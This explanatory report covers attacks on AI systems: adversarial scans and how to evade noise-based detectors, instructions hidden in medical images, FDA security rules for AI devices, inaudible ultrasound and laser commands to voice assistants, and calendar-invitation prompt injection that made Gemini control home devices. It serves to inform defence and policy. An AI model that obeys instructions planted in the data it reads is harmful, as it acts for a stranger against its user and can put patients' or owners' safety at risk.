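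These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer, which is reasonable because a failed attack does little harm. With the failures and all 624 test X-rays included, the detector flagged 86.1% of attacked images for one of the models. The rate rose to 98.0% when the researchers kept only the 429 X-rays that the model had originally classified correctly and confidently. A hospital could not select scans this way, because it would need to know the right diagnosis and have the unaltered image.

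A more serious weakness is that each multi-step attack stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, so the attacked images were close to the model's decision boundary, where noise most easily reverses the result. A real attacker could continue until the model was confident in the wrong answer, as PGD did in 2018.

An attacker who knew about the detector could also prepare for the noise:

max over d in D of: average over noise n of L(f(x + d + n), y)

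An attacker could look for a change to the scan that keeps the model wrong on average after the software has added noise. If they find one, the prediction changes little when noise is added, so the detector doesn't flag the scan. Finlayson and colleagues had used the same kind of averaging in 2018 to make patches that worked at any angle. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an attack adapted to their method, but they did not test one. Their results show only how well the detector works against an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

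The text-guided X-rays might also be harder to detect this way. Blurring and compression barely restored the models' performance on them, so a little noise may not undo the changes either. None of the studies discussed here tested the detector on those images.

False alarms from software that detects these changes would be easier to handle than those from software that looks for forged scans. At a false alarm rate of 3%, a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would have about six wrongly flagged. A radiologist could ignore the diagnostic model's output for those six and read them as usual. If the model works without a radiologist, someone has to be available to read them.

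### Written instructions inside a scan

Some newer models, called vision-language models, accept images and text together and reply in ordinary sentences. They can read words that appear in a picture, so an attacker can use the scan itself for prompt injection. The attacker could add a line of tiny or very faint text that tells the model to report healthy tissue. If the model treats the line as part of its instructions, it may leave out a tumour that is plainly visible.

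Writing an instruction into a scan requires much less skill than the other attacks. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or a substitute model, and can use plain English. The same instruction might work on several products. Software could remove writing from each scan, but many medical images contain legitimate text, such as a letter that marks the left or right side of the body. The filter would have to keep those labels and still find words too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would not address the problem, because the model reads the text correctly and then wrongly follows it.

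### How far a radiologist protects the patient

A doctor should still see the original diagnosis in an adversarial example, so experiments need to include people as well as models. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) did this with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to read their altered X-rays, and the clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the 15-disease task.

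The first figure supports the claim that the attack fools the model and leaves the diagnosis visible. The second is less convincing because the clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images. The generator may sometimes have redrawn the disease itself, in which case the model was not necessarily wrong. Some readings could also have changed because doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. One clinician is too few to separate these explanations, and Pal and colleagues call for a larger test with several radiologists.

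A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the model's output should therefore reach the right diagnosis despite most of these attacks, though they may never realise that an attack took place. Radiologists were less able to protect against the forged CT scans, which misled them as well.

A radiologist's review gives less protection when the model acts first. If the model sets the order in which scans are read, an attack can move a scan of a collapsed lung from the top of the list to the bottom, and the radiologist may make the right diagnosis hours late. If the model marks suspicious areas, a false mark can draw attention away from the real problem. There may be no protection when a system diagnoses retinopathy on its own, or when an insurer's model decides a claim without anyone reviewing the image.

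It is also unclear how well these attacks would work against products in use. Finlayson, Ma, Pal, Malatyński and their co-authors all attacked research models that they or other academics had trained, and none tested a commercial product cleared by a regulator. Finlayson and colleagues point out that some clinical products used similar network designs, so their results are a reason for concern. But a maker normally keeps its model's weights secret, and its software may resize or compress a scan in ways that disrupt a carefully calculated change. Pal and colleagues leave attacks without inside knowledge to future work.

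### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who could run such tests. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, examined whether AI agents, language models that can write and run programs by themselves, could do the work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions. It had to program four tests and combine the results into one score:

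score = 100 × (0.35 × A + 0.25 × M + 0.20 × C + 0.20 × B)

A measures resistance to FGSM, and M measures resistance to membership inference. C measures whether the predicted risks match what happens to patients. B measures how far a patient's data can move towards the data of a patient with the opposite outcome before the model's prediction changes.

Three language models each attempted six versions of the task three times, 54 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, succeeded in 11. In five of its failures it stopped before saving a report, and in the other two it added up the score wrongly or submitted an empty file. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $8 with GPT-4.1, less than a dollar per run.

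The experiment used two datasets, neither of which contained scans. One had 30 measurements of breast cells for each patient, and the other had eight basic facts about intensive-care patients, such as age and heart rate. The clinical models were also much simpler than the networks that read images, and Eniolade acknowledges that the task would need changes to cover those networks. The instructions gave every step of each attack, so the agents showed that they could carry out a security test, but not that they could design one or find an unexpected weakness.

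The score is also open to question. It comes from an earlier paper by Eniolade that has not been peer reviewed. A clinical model with no resistance to FGSM and perfect marks on everything else would score 65, which falls under "conditional" rather than "not recommended". Part C makes up a fifth of the score, though it measures ordinary reliability, which a model can lack even when nobody is attacking it.

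Two of the clinical models had perfect scores for resisting FGSM after adversarial training. They were built from decision trees, which have no gradients, so the agents had to calculate the attack using a simpler substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the training may have worked, or that the substitute may have pointed the attack in the wrong direction. Whichever explanation is right, the agents' scores matched the reference answers because the reference solution used the same method.

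Cheap audits could still be useful for repeating a well-designed test whenever a maker updates its product. The agents in this experiment had the model file, which hospitals usually don't receive when they buy a diagnostic product. A hospital would need the maker's cooperation or a test that uses only the product's outputs.

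## US security rules for AI medical devices

Since March 2023, companies applying to sell an internet-connected medical device in the US have had to show the FDA how they will keep it secure. This requirement comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The section covers AI products as well as infusion pumps and heart monitors, but it does not mention AI.

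### What section 524B requires

The full text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, takes up less than a page. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software the maker has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that applies to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
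- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates and patches;
- give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

The maker must patch critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible and other unacceptable ones on a regular cycle. The law sets no deadline in days, so the maker must justify the length of the cycle.

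The FDA interprets the definition broadly. Under its main guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port or a Bluetooth radio counts as able to connect, even if the maker never meant it to go online. Diagnostic software that receives scans over a hospital network would almost always qualify.

Section 524B's security duties apply only when a device's maker must file an application with the FDA, so they do not cover devices that the agency exempts from review before sale. In April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology software, citing performance and monitoring. Granting the request would also have freed new products of that kind from the security duties.

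### What the FDA can refuse

The law does not apply to applications filed before 29 March 2023, and the FDA gave companies until 1 October that year to adjust. Since then, the agency has been able to refuse to accept applications that do not meet the requirements, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Companies now submit most 510(k) applications through an electronic form. The FDA puts an application on hold if answers or attachments in the cybersecurity section are missing or inaccurate, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

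The FDA can still reject a complete application. It gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently discovered threat. Reviewers might ask for more test data. If the data were inadequate, they would probably find that the software was not substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with. That finding would prevent the maker from selling it through the 510(k) route.

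Once a device is on sale, a company commits a prohibited act if it fails to maintain secure processes or provide the required patches, and the government can take it to court.

### Law and recommendation

Section 524B does not define "reasonable assurance" or name any test. The FDA's guidance provides more than 50 pages of detail, but it is not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a maker may use another method that satisfies the law. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still advises companies to check their practices against the guidance. That is sensible because the FDA also decides whether to clear the product.

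The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance differs little from the previous version. In June 2025 the agency replaced its 2023 guidance, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulatory affairs. The main addition was a section on cyber devices, which the agency had earlier published as a draft, according to Medtech Insight's *Cybersecurity Guidance Update Lays Out ‘Cyber Device’ Rules*. The FDA issued the current version on 3 February 2026, a day after a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems took effect. The regulation makes the international standard ISO 13485 part of US law, so the FDA changed the guidance's references to match.

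The FDA revised its cybersecurity guidance through a procedure meant for minor changes and clarifications, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, reports no new technical requirements. The revision therefore did not change the need to test models against attacks.

The quality regulation is binding and requires makers to validate their software and manage its risks. The FDA considers that this may include security, but it does not judge compliance with the regulation when it decides a 510(k) application. Section 524B also allows the FDA to add binding security requirements by regulation but does not require it to.

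### What the FDA asks about the model

The guidance sets the same security aims for devices with AI as for other devices, including keeping data authentic, limiting access and making updates possible. The tests it recommends don't include one against adversarial examples. The closest are robustness and fuzz testing, in which software sends a program many random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves.

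Fuzz testing would probably miss an adversarial example, which is a valid image file with carefully chosen changes. In the earlier CT example, random pixel changes largely cancelled out, so a tester could send that model thousands of randomly altered scans and never see a wrong diagnosis.

Other parts of the guidance give makers more reason to consider the model. The FDA says past incidents cannot show how likely a cyberattack is, and tells makers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A maker following this advice could not dismiss adversarial examples just because nobody has recorded their use against a patient. It could still argue that an attacker would struggle to get the model's weights.

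In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance specifically on AI in medical devices. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, list the threats it names:

- data poisoning;
- model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and model stealing;
- evasion;
- data leakage;
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones;
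- bias;
- performance drift caused by an attacker.

Overfitting and bias can also arise by accident, so developers may already test for them without considering an attacker. But a developer who tests only ordinary scans will not see evasion.

The FDA has not finalized the draft guidance, which would remain a recommendation even once final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. If the FDA takes the whole year, the guidance will have been a draft for about two years and eight months.

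### What recognition of AAMI CR515 means

Manufacturers can already consult a document on attacks against machine learning models. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published CR515:2025, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning-enabled medical devices*, which covers threats at each stage from data collection through design and deployment to maintenance. AAMI (2026) announced in March that the FDA had added it to its database of recognised consensus standards.

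CR515 is a consensus report, not a full standard, despite the name of the database. AAMI chose this short guidance format because the threats were developing quickly and it could produce a report faster than a standard.

The FDA recognizes CR515 as a suitable reference, so manufacturers can cite it in an application to support their choice of methods. They do not have to follow it, and a manufacturer that cites it must still show that its own device is secure. Compliance with ISO 13485, however, is compulsory because the FDA wrote that standard into a regulation.

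Recognition may still have some practical effect. A reviewer asking about poisoning or evasion can now cite a document the agency has accepted, and a company will find it harder to claim that the threats were unknown. But AAMI has an interest in making recognition seem important, and its announcement gives no evidence of how many manufacturers use CR515.

### One mammogram product's application

Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms. The software runs on a hospital server and receives images from the hospital's archive. The company files a 510(k) application comparing the software with an older product.

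The application should include a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system, how, and what would stop them. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Mirsky and colleagues gained similar access to a network with their hidden device. The company should therefore consider what happens if someone alters a mammogram on its way to the software.

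It might answer this threat with encryption and digital signatures, then test whether the software rejects altered files. These protections are useful, but they would not stop someone who alters the image before the machine signs it. The application could also look thorough even if no one had tested the model.

A test against adversarial examples could appear in several places:

| Part of the application | What it could contain | Does anything require it? |
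|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker who alters mammograms to mislead the model | The FDA recommends a threat model but does not name this attack |
| Tests of protections | The model's accuracy on altered mammograms | Recommended if the threat model includes the attack |
| Vulnerability tests | Adversarial examples among the unexpected inputs | The FDA recommends testing such inputs but does not name adversarial examples |
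| Penetration test | An outside team's attempts to fool the model | Recommended, but the company can set a scope that leaves out the model |
| Answers to reviewers | Further results for altered mammograms | Only if a reviewer asks |

The company largely decides whether its device is tested for evasion, because its threat model determines much of what it tests. If the threat model omits evasion, an FDA reviewer would have to notice the gap and ask about it. The agency can ask, and it can refuse clearance if the answer is inadequate. The company could reply that its product is no less safe than the older one because both have the same weakness. This argument might work because the review compares the two products, although the FDA also considers new threats in the places where a device will be used.

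The FDA recommends that device makers state who did any penetration test (an attempt to break into the product), how long it took, what it covered and how independent the testers were from the developers. If an outside company did the test, the FDA also recommends submitting that company's original report. These details go to the FDA, and a hospital may never see them.

The software bill of materials would be more useful to the hospital. If someone discovers a flaw in a common image-processing library, the hospital can check which of its products use that library. The law does not specify whether a pre-trained network counts as a software component. If the list left such networks out, the hospital could not use it to find out that several products had started from the same network and might be open to the same attack.

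The company might retrain the model a year later and need a new clearance. The FDA recommends less paperwork for changes unlikely to affect security, such as changing an algorithm without altering the software's structure or connections. A retrained model could fit that description. However, new training data can greatly change how the same type of model responds to an attack, as in the Lending Club tests. The FDA intends to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask for new tests.

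### What public records show

Mitra and colleagues examined the public summaries of AI devices in FDA records up to April 2025. For over 65% of devices, the summary either did not explain how the maker had assessed security or described methods that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment before 2014, but such mentions have become more common since.

The 65% figure shows that a hospital usually cannot judge a product's security from its public summary. It does not show that 65% of makers broke the law, because many of the devices predate section 524B and a public summary leaves out much of what a company sends to the FDA. The researchers also develop their own assessment tools, so they may be quick to find existing methods inadequate.

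The team also examined 15 devices closely and judged 11 vulnerable to false data injection, in which an attacker uses connected equipment to feed a model false readings or altered images. One was MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer and could receive altered images through a vulnerable archive server. Another was IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician. The researchers report that the camera it uses comes with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known vulnerabilities.

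The researchers assessed the 15 products without attacking any of them. They matched each product with published attacks on similar models and known flaws in equipment it might connect to. For at least seven products, they had to guess which type of model the maker used. The results show plausible routes for an attack, but not that one would succeed.

Ordinary software flaws are easier to document. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products. Working attack methods were publicly available for 160 of them. The survey covered medical devices generally, so it does not show whether AI products are more or less secure than others.

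Attacks on AI medical devices are hard to identify from adverse event reports. For example, a cancer missed because of an altered scan would probably be counted among the ordinary false negatives. One study found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for AI devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% described injuries. Poor image quality accounted for 421 reports and false negatives for 103.

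There is a similar gap in recalls. Mitra and colleagues' examples for AI devices involve faults such as wrong orientation labels on CT images, which affected 828 scanners. They also found security recalls of insulin pumps, including one that affected more than 90,000 users because of a weakness in the pumps' remote controls. The maker of the IntelePACS archive software also issued a recall over a security weakness. None of these recalls involved a model that was open to adversarial examples.

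There is no public measure of how strictly the FDA enforces section 524B. Mitra and colleagues describe no penalties under it, but their study was not designed to look for any. The FDA usually does not make it public when it turns down an application, so the lack of known cases could mean either that makers comply or that refusals went unreported.

The FDA applies section 524B to a device authorised before the section took effect only if the maker changes it enough to need a new application. A hospital can therefore keep using an older device whose maker never had to submit a vulnerability plan or a list of software components. The FDA can still use its general powers to act against an unsafe older device, because Congress left those powers in place, according to notes in the U.S. Code. But it would first have to identify the problem without the documents that makers of newer devices must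 supply.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI. These include products that draft reports or answer questions about a scan, and such products may be vulnerable to written instructions hidden in an image. The paper sets no rules and is not even draft guidance, as the National Law Review (2026) emphasises. The public can comment until 19 October 2026.

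One idea in the paper is to assess a device somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors. The maker would first measure the device's performance on standard tests, then confirm the results in real or simulated clinical use. Scrutiny could depend on how important the device's output is and how independently the device acts. After sale, the maker might have to monitor the device's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may have built and can change.

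Neither the FDA's announcement nor the National Law Review's summary lists security as a separate topic. Section 524B would still apply to these devices, but the proposed assessment could miss attacks if it used only ordinary cases. A model might describe thousands of normal scans correctly and still follow an instruction hidden in another scan. Medical exams for doctors don't need to test for this, because a doctor who noticed such an instruction would not obey it.

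Relying on another company's model also makes a device harder to fix. If the foundation model follows hidden instructions, the device maker may be able to filter its inputs but not retrain it. The FDA's existing guidance recommends a plan for updating or replacing outside software when support ends or other problems arise. Such a plan is more important for a device that uses generative AI, but replacing the foundation model could change every answer the device gives, so the maker would have to repeat much of its testing.

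Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the main items on the FDA's list of priorities for 2027. The guidance could address prompt injection explicitly, but the current discussion paper does not commit the agency to doing so.

### Flexible rules or compulsory tests

Manufacturers have good arguments against a fixed test. Attacks change quickly, and a regulation that required resistance to FGSM would encourage companies to train against FGSM, which may not protect a model against other attacks. Defences can also make a model less accurate on ordinary scans, and a small loss of accuracy for every patient might do more harm than an attack that nobody has yet recorded outside research.

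Products also differ in how much damage an attack could do, depending partly on whether a doctor checks the output. The FDA currently lets makers match their security work to the risk, which matters especially to small companies with a single product.

The case for compulsory testing is that testing is currently optional and can put a careful company at a disadvantage. A maker that tests its model against attack may find a weakness that delays the product, while a competitor that does not test has nothing to report. Hospitals rarely see the results, so they cannot easily reward the more careful company. Mitra and colleagues argue that current assessments often overlook weaknesses in the model and that makers should address them before sale, though they do not propose one compulsory test. The FDA acknowledges that security problems can be harder to fix once a device is on the market.

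The manufacturers' objections are stronger against a rule that names one attack or sets one pass mark than against a duty to test the model and report the results. The FDA could use its power under section 524B to require each maker to explain how someone might make its model give wrong results, have testers who know the defences try to do it, and submit what they find. A maker could still argue that a weakness posed little risk, but it could no longer leave evasion out of its threat model. Hospitals would also need to see a summary of the results to choose the safer product.

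## Voice commands that people nearby cannot hear

A smart speaker picks up sound from anyone within range and often acts without checking who spoke. A burglar could shout "open the garage" through a window, but the owner might hear. Since 2017, researchers have found several ways to give an assistant commands that adults in the room cannot hear. These attacks exploit the microphone, not the speech-recognition model.

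### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People can hear frequencies up to about 20 kilohertz (kHz), or 20,000 vibrations a second. Speech needs nothing higher, so a phone or smart speaker filters out ultrasound, the frequencies above that limit, before it digitises the signal. The weakness lies earlier in the chain. An ideal microphone and amplifier would produce a signal exactly proportional to the incoming sound, s. Real ones also add a little of its square:

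output = A × s + B × s²

A is the ordinary gain, and B is much smaller. To send a command m, the attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with it, much as AM radio carries a voice. The sound is then s = (1 + m) × cos(ωt), where ω sets the pitch of the tone. Because cos² is ½ plus a tone at twice the pitch, the squared term becomes

B × s² = ½B × (1 + 2m + m²) + ultrasound

The filter removes the ultrasound, including everything from the A term. It leaves a constant, some distortion from m², and B × m, which is the command at its original frequencies. The command therefore becomes ordinary speech only inside the device, and the filter cannot remove it without removing other speech as well.

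The speech-recognition model then transcribes the signal correctly, so adversarial training would not help, just as it would not help against a forged CT scan. *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes a protective material for microphones, distinguishes these attacks from adversarial audio, in which the attacker hides a command in audible music or conversation. Only adversarial audio is evasion in the strict sense.

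### The first ultrasound tests, in 2017

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested silent commands on 16 products, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. The commands started a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode, played music on the Echo and interfered with the car's navigation. Only the iPhone 6 Plus recognised none of the commands, although it responded to the wake word from 2 cm away. The products are old, and some of the assistants no longer exist.

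Distance was the main limit. The longest range was 175 cm. Only three of the 16 products recognised commands from more than a metre away, and six had to be within 20 cm. An attacker cannot extend the range just by turning up the power, because the loudspeaker also has a squared term and starts to play the command audibly. Another team later reached about 7.6 metres by splitting the command among 61 speakers.

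Background noise also lowered the success rate. In simulated office noise, an Apple Watch carried out a command to turn on airplane mode every time. The rate fell to 80% with café noise and 30% with street noise. Most of the tests used laboratory equipment. A portable version built around a phone worked from 2 cm away, or from 27 cm with an added amplifier.

### Commands sent by laser, in 2019

A microphone can also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020, first made public in November 2019) pointed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied its brightness in step with a recorded command. The light disturbs the microphone's chip directly and probably makes its membrane vibrate too, so the attack does not rely on ultrasound or the squared term. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque resin, the membrane still responded.

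All 17 devices tested accepted commands sent by laser. Two smart speakers responded from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor, to a beam no stronger than that of a legal US laser pointer. The two Android phones responded only within 5 metres, even with a beam 12 times as strong.

In the most realistic test, the researchers aimed from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill in another building 75 metres away, and the command got through a closed double-glazed window. In other tests, they used voice commands to unlock a front door fitted with a smart lock. They could also unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of park. A Tesla unlocked but would not start without its key nearby.

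The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone, a steady aim and some knowledge of the device model. Closing a blind or moving the speaker away from the window would stop the attack. Laser commands therefore mainly threaten smart speakers that stay in one visible place.

### Ordinary loudspeakers and tabletops

Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, used the victim's own speaker, so the attacker does not need a special one. The attacker hides the signal in a video, an app or the sound of an online meeting, and the victim's television or laptop plays it. The signal is near the upper limit of human hearing, at frequencies that ordinary speakers can still play. Xia and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that some young children can hear it.

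The researchers tested 17 devices. According to *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), a press release from the University of Texas at San Antonio, Siri responded only to its owner's voice, while the other assistants accepted any voice, even a robotic one. On an iPhone, the attacker could silence Siri's replies without turning down the video, because the two have separate volume settings. With other assistants, the owner might hear the reply.

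More devices were vulnerable to sound from another device than to sound from their own speaker. Sound from a television or car speaker also reached further than sound from a phone. The sound has to be fairly loud for the attack to work, and earphones prevent it because too little sound reaches the microphone.

Commands can also travel through furniture. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, fixed a small transmitter under a table and sent ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Objects on the table made little difference, though they block ultrasound sent through the air. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, so parts of the command arrive at different times and the words blur. The researchers located the phone from the sound it made when its owner put it down, then altered the command in advance to cancel the blurring. They also cloned the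 owner's voice from about five seconds of speech.

On six phones, the new attack's median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command. An older tabletop attack that did not correct for blurring woke the assistants no more than 74% of the time. Half of the new attack's commands still worked at a range of 113 to 158 cm, depending on the material. Thickness mattered more than material. At the higher of two power levels, the success rate fell from 84% through 10 mm of wood to about 33% through 20 mm.

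These rates may be lower on an unfamiliar table, because the program was trained on recordings from the same materials it was tested on. The attacker also needs access to the underside of the table and a sample of the owner's voice.

Liu and colleagues tested phones including a Samsung Galaxy S6 from 2015 and a Galaxy S24 from 2024, and they report similar results for phones from the same maker. Nine years of new models seem to have brought little protection against this kind of attack. In 2026 Ling, Hu and colleagues found in *Sirens' Whisper* that inaudible commands could still be delivered to assistants built on language models.

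### Voice matching and PINs

An assistant can compare a speaker's voice with samples from its owner. This stops a careless attacker, but the match has to be loose enough to recognise an owner who has a cold or is in a noisy room. In the 2017 tests, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could wake it. Two years later, an online service with 18 English voices included a match for each of the four phones and tablets in the laser study. Those devices checked only the wake word, so a different voice could speak the rest of the command.

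Voice cloning weakens voice matching further. It can work from five seconds of speech, which is less than most people leave on a voicemail greeting, so makers can no longer assume that an attacker will struggle to get a sample.

Smart speakers had less protection than phones. In 2019 voice matching was off by default and mainly served to personalise answers. Someone with an unfamiliar voice could not buy things through a Google Home or Alexa speaker but could use it to unlock a door. The makers had a practical reason to be lenient, since families share these devices and guests use them. Accepting only registered voices would make a speaker more secure, but a babysitter could not use it to turn on the lights.

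A PIN still helps when an attacker copies the owner's voice perfectly, but the owner has to say it aloud, and anyone in earshot can learn it. Its strength also depends on who wrote the software. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app, while Google Assistant left PIN checks to the makers of connected products. One popular smart lock set no limit on guesses. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that tried a new code every 13 seconds, fast enough to try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 36 hours. Garage door openers often asked for no PIN at all.

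The assistant could instead ask a simple random question before it acts. An attacker behind a closed window cannot hear the question, and a command recorded in advance would not include the answer. Asking the owner to unlock a phone gives stronger protection, and in 2019 the Siri and Alexa phone apps already required this for some commands. Either step makes a voice assistant less convenient, so makers would probably have to limit it to commands that control doors, alarms and payments.

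### Filters, detectors and jamming

Better hardware would stop ultrasound before the squared term can act on it. The iPhone 6 Plus, a mass-market phone, largely resisted the attack, but this may have been an accident of its parts, because the later iPhone 6s and 7 Plus both accepted silent commands in the same tests. *MetaGuardian* describes practical difficulties with changing commercial microphones and adding external filters. A light barrier over the microphone would be a separate fix and would have to block infrared as well as visible light.

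Software can look for traces that the ultrasound leaves in the recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that correctly classified all 14 of its test clips, seven of which were attacks. This is very little evidence, because a detector that misses a quarter of attacks would still catch seven in a row about 13% of the time.

A later method, EarArray, detects silent commands by comparing the sound's strength at several microphones, since ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, reports that EarArray detected these commands with 99.0% accuracy. If a detector wrongly rejected 1% of genuine commands, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have to repeat one about every five days. Liu and colleagues object that a warning may come after the assistant has already carried out the command.

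Their own defence jams the attack by having the phone continuously play a faint, high-pitched signal. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone's squared term mixes it with the jamming signal, which covers the command with noise. Ordinary speech contains no ultrasonic tone for the jamming to mix with, so the assistant still understands it. In tests with three kinds of ultrasonic attack, the jamming blocked more than 98% of commands and did not stop the owner's voice from waking the assistant.

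The researchers did not test the jamming against an attacker who knew about it and designed around it. The jamming signal is also at 18 kHz, and a phone that emitted it all day could bother children, who can hear that range. Zhang and colleagues avoided the range in their attack for this reason.

Jamming and ultrasound detectors would not stop a laser attack, because the laser creates ordinary speech frequencies inside the microphone. A device could detect the attack by comparing the signals from its microphones, since sound reaches all of them but a narrow beam reaches only one. Products in 2019 did not require the signals to match, and an attacker could get around this check with a beam wide enough to cover every microphone.

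| Protection | Main cost to the user | What the tests found in products |
|---|---|---|
| Voice matching | Setup, and refusals for guests or a hoarse owner | On by default on phones in 2019, off on smart speakers |
| PIN or confirmation | An extra step, and a code that others may overhear | Common for locks and alarms in 2019, often missing for garage doors |
| Hardware filter or light barrier | A new device or an add-on | One iPhone model largely resisted ultrasound, but later ones did not |
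| Ultrasound detection | Some genuine commands rejected | Shown in research only |
| Jamming | Battery use, and a noise that children may hear | Shown in research only |

The makers have known about these weaknesses for years. Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook about the laser attack before publishing it. The findings about default settings and PINs describe products as they were in 2019 and 2020. Companies can change such settings through an update, but a microphone is harder to change after sale. Qian Chen, who led the work on ordinary loudspeakers, told UTSA that manufacturers would need to fix the microphone's design.

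Software defences could therefore reach more homes sooner. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) proposes one against inaudible commands. Buyers cannot easily find out whether a device includes any such protection, so product-security law may matter more here than customer demand.

### Whether a criminal would bother

None of these studies reports anyone using an inaudible command to steal or do harm. The studies tested devices and did not look for crimes, so such cases could exist. Assistants commonly log the commands they receive, so an attack would leave some evidence. But the log entry would look like any other request, and an owner who found the garage open might assume a family member had opened it.

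These attacks require special equipment and a position close to the victim, which is the usual reason for doubting that criminals will use them. The cost of the equipment is the weaker part of this argument. Liu and colleagues list expensive equipment as a drawback of the laser attack, but Sugawara's team had already built a working version for a few hundred dollars. The extra parts for the portable ultrasound attack cost less than $3.

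The attacker's need to be nearby is a better reason to doubt the threat, at least for attacks through air and tabletops. Someone who can hide a transmitter under a person's table can probably find an easier way to rob them. The attack makes more sense for spying, because a silent call lets the attacker listen to the room while the phone stays where its owner left it.

The laser works from across a street, which weakens the argument. Few burglars would set up a telescope and tripod when they could break a window, but opening a garage with a laser leaves no broken glass, so the theft may take longer to discover.

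Commands hidden in a video avoid the problem of distance, and one video can reach thousands of homes. But the attacker doesn't know whose device has responded, so unlocking a door is useless without an address. Only commands that benefit the attacker from a distance, such as a purchase or a message, would be worth sending. Many would fail because the volume was too low, the viewer wore earphones or the assistant required the owner's voice. Newer assistants also read messages and calendars, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions there and avoid the difficulties of using sound.

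## Hidden instructions to assistants built on language models

An attacker can hide an instruction in a calendar invitation, which the assistant fetches when its owner asks about the day's appointments. The attacker does not need to be near the victim's microphone or copy anyone's voice. In 2025 researchers used such invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open an apartment's windows, turn on a boiler and stream video from a phone.

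### How assistants came to read strangers' text

An older assistant with a fixed list of commands could read out an appointment titled "open the garage" without opening anything, because it took commands only from its owner's speech.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini, an assistant built on a language model, handles a request. A central model, the orchestrator, receives the request and plans how to meet it. It then calls on agents, each with tools for one service, such as Google Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. If the user asks about appointments, the calendar agent looks them up and returns them as text. The orchestrator reads this text, writes an answer and decides whether to do anything else. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation can therefore have their text read by the same model that controls the heating through Google Home.

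### Why the model confuses data with requests

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Write s for the maker's standing instructions, u for the user's request and t for the text that the assistant has fetched. The software joins all three into one sequence, and the model calculates

P(next token | s, u, t)

for every token it could produce. Some of the tokens it produces form an answer to the user, and others form a call to a tool. If the model produces a call to open a window, the software carries it out. An instruction anywhere in the sequence can make that call more likely, whoever wrote it.

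The software can label where the calendar data start and end. But the labels are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them to make part of an invitation look like a new request from the user. Developers can also train the model to give less weight to instructions in the calendar data. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

Databases behind websites had a similar weakness, because visitors could type commands into a form. Programmers can stop the database from running them by sending the visitor's data separately from the program's own command. A language model, however, receives commands and data in the same sequence.

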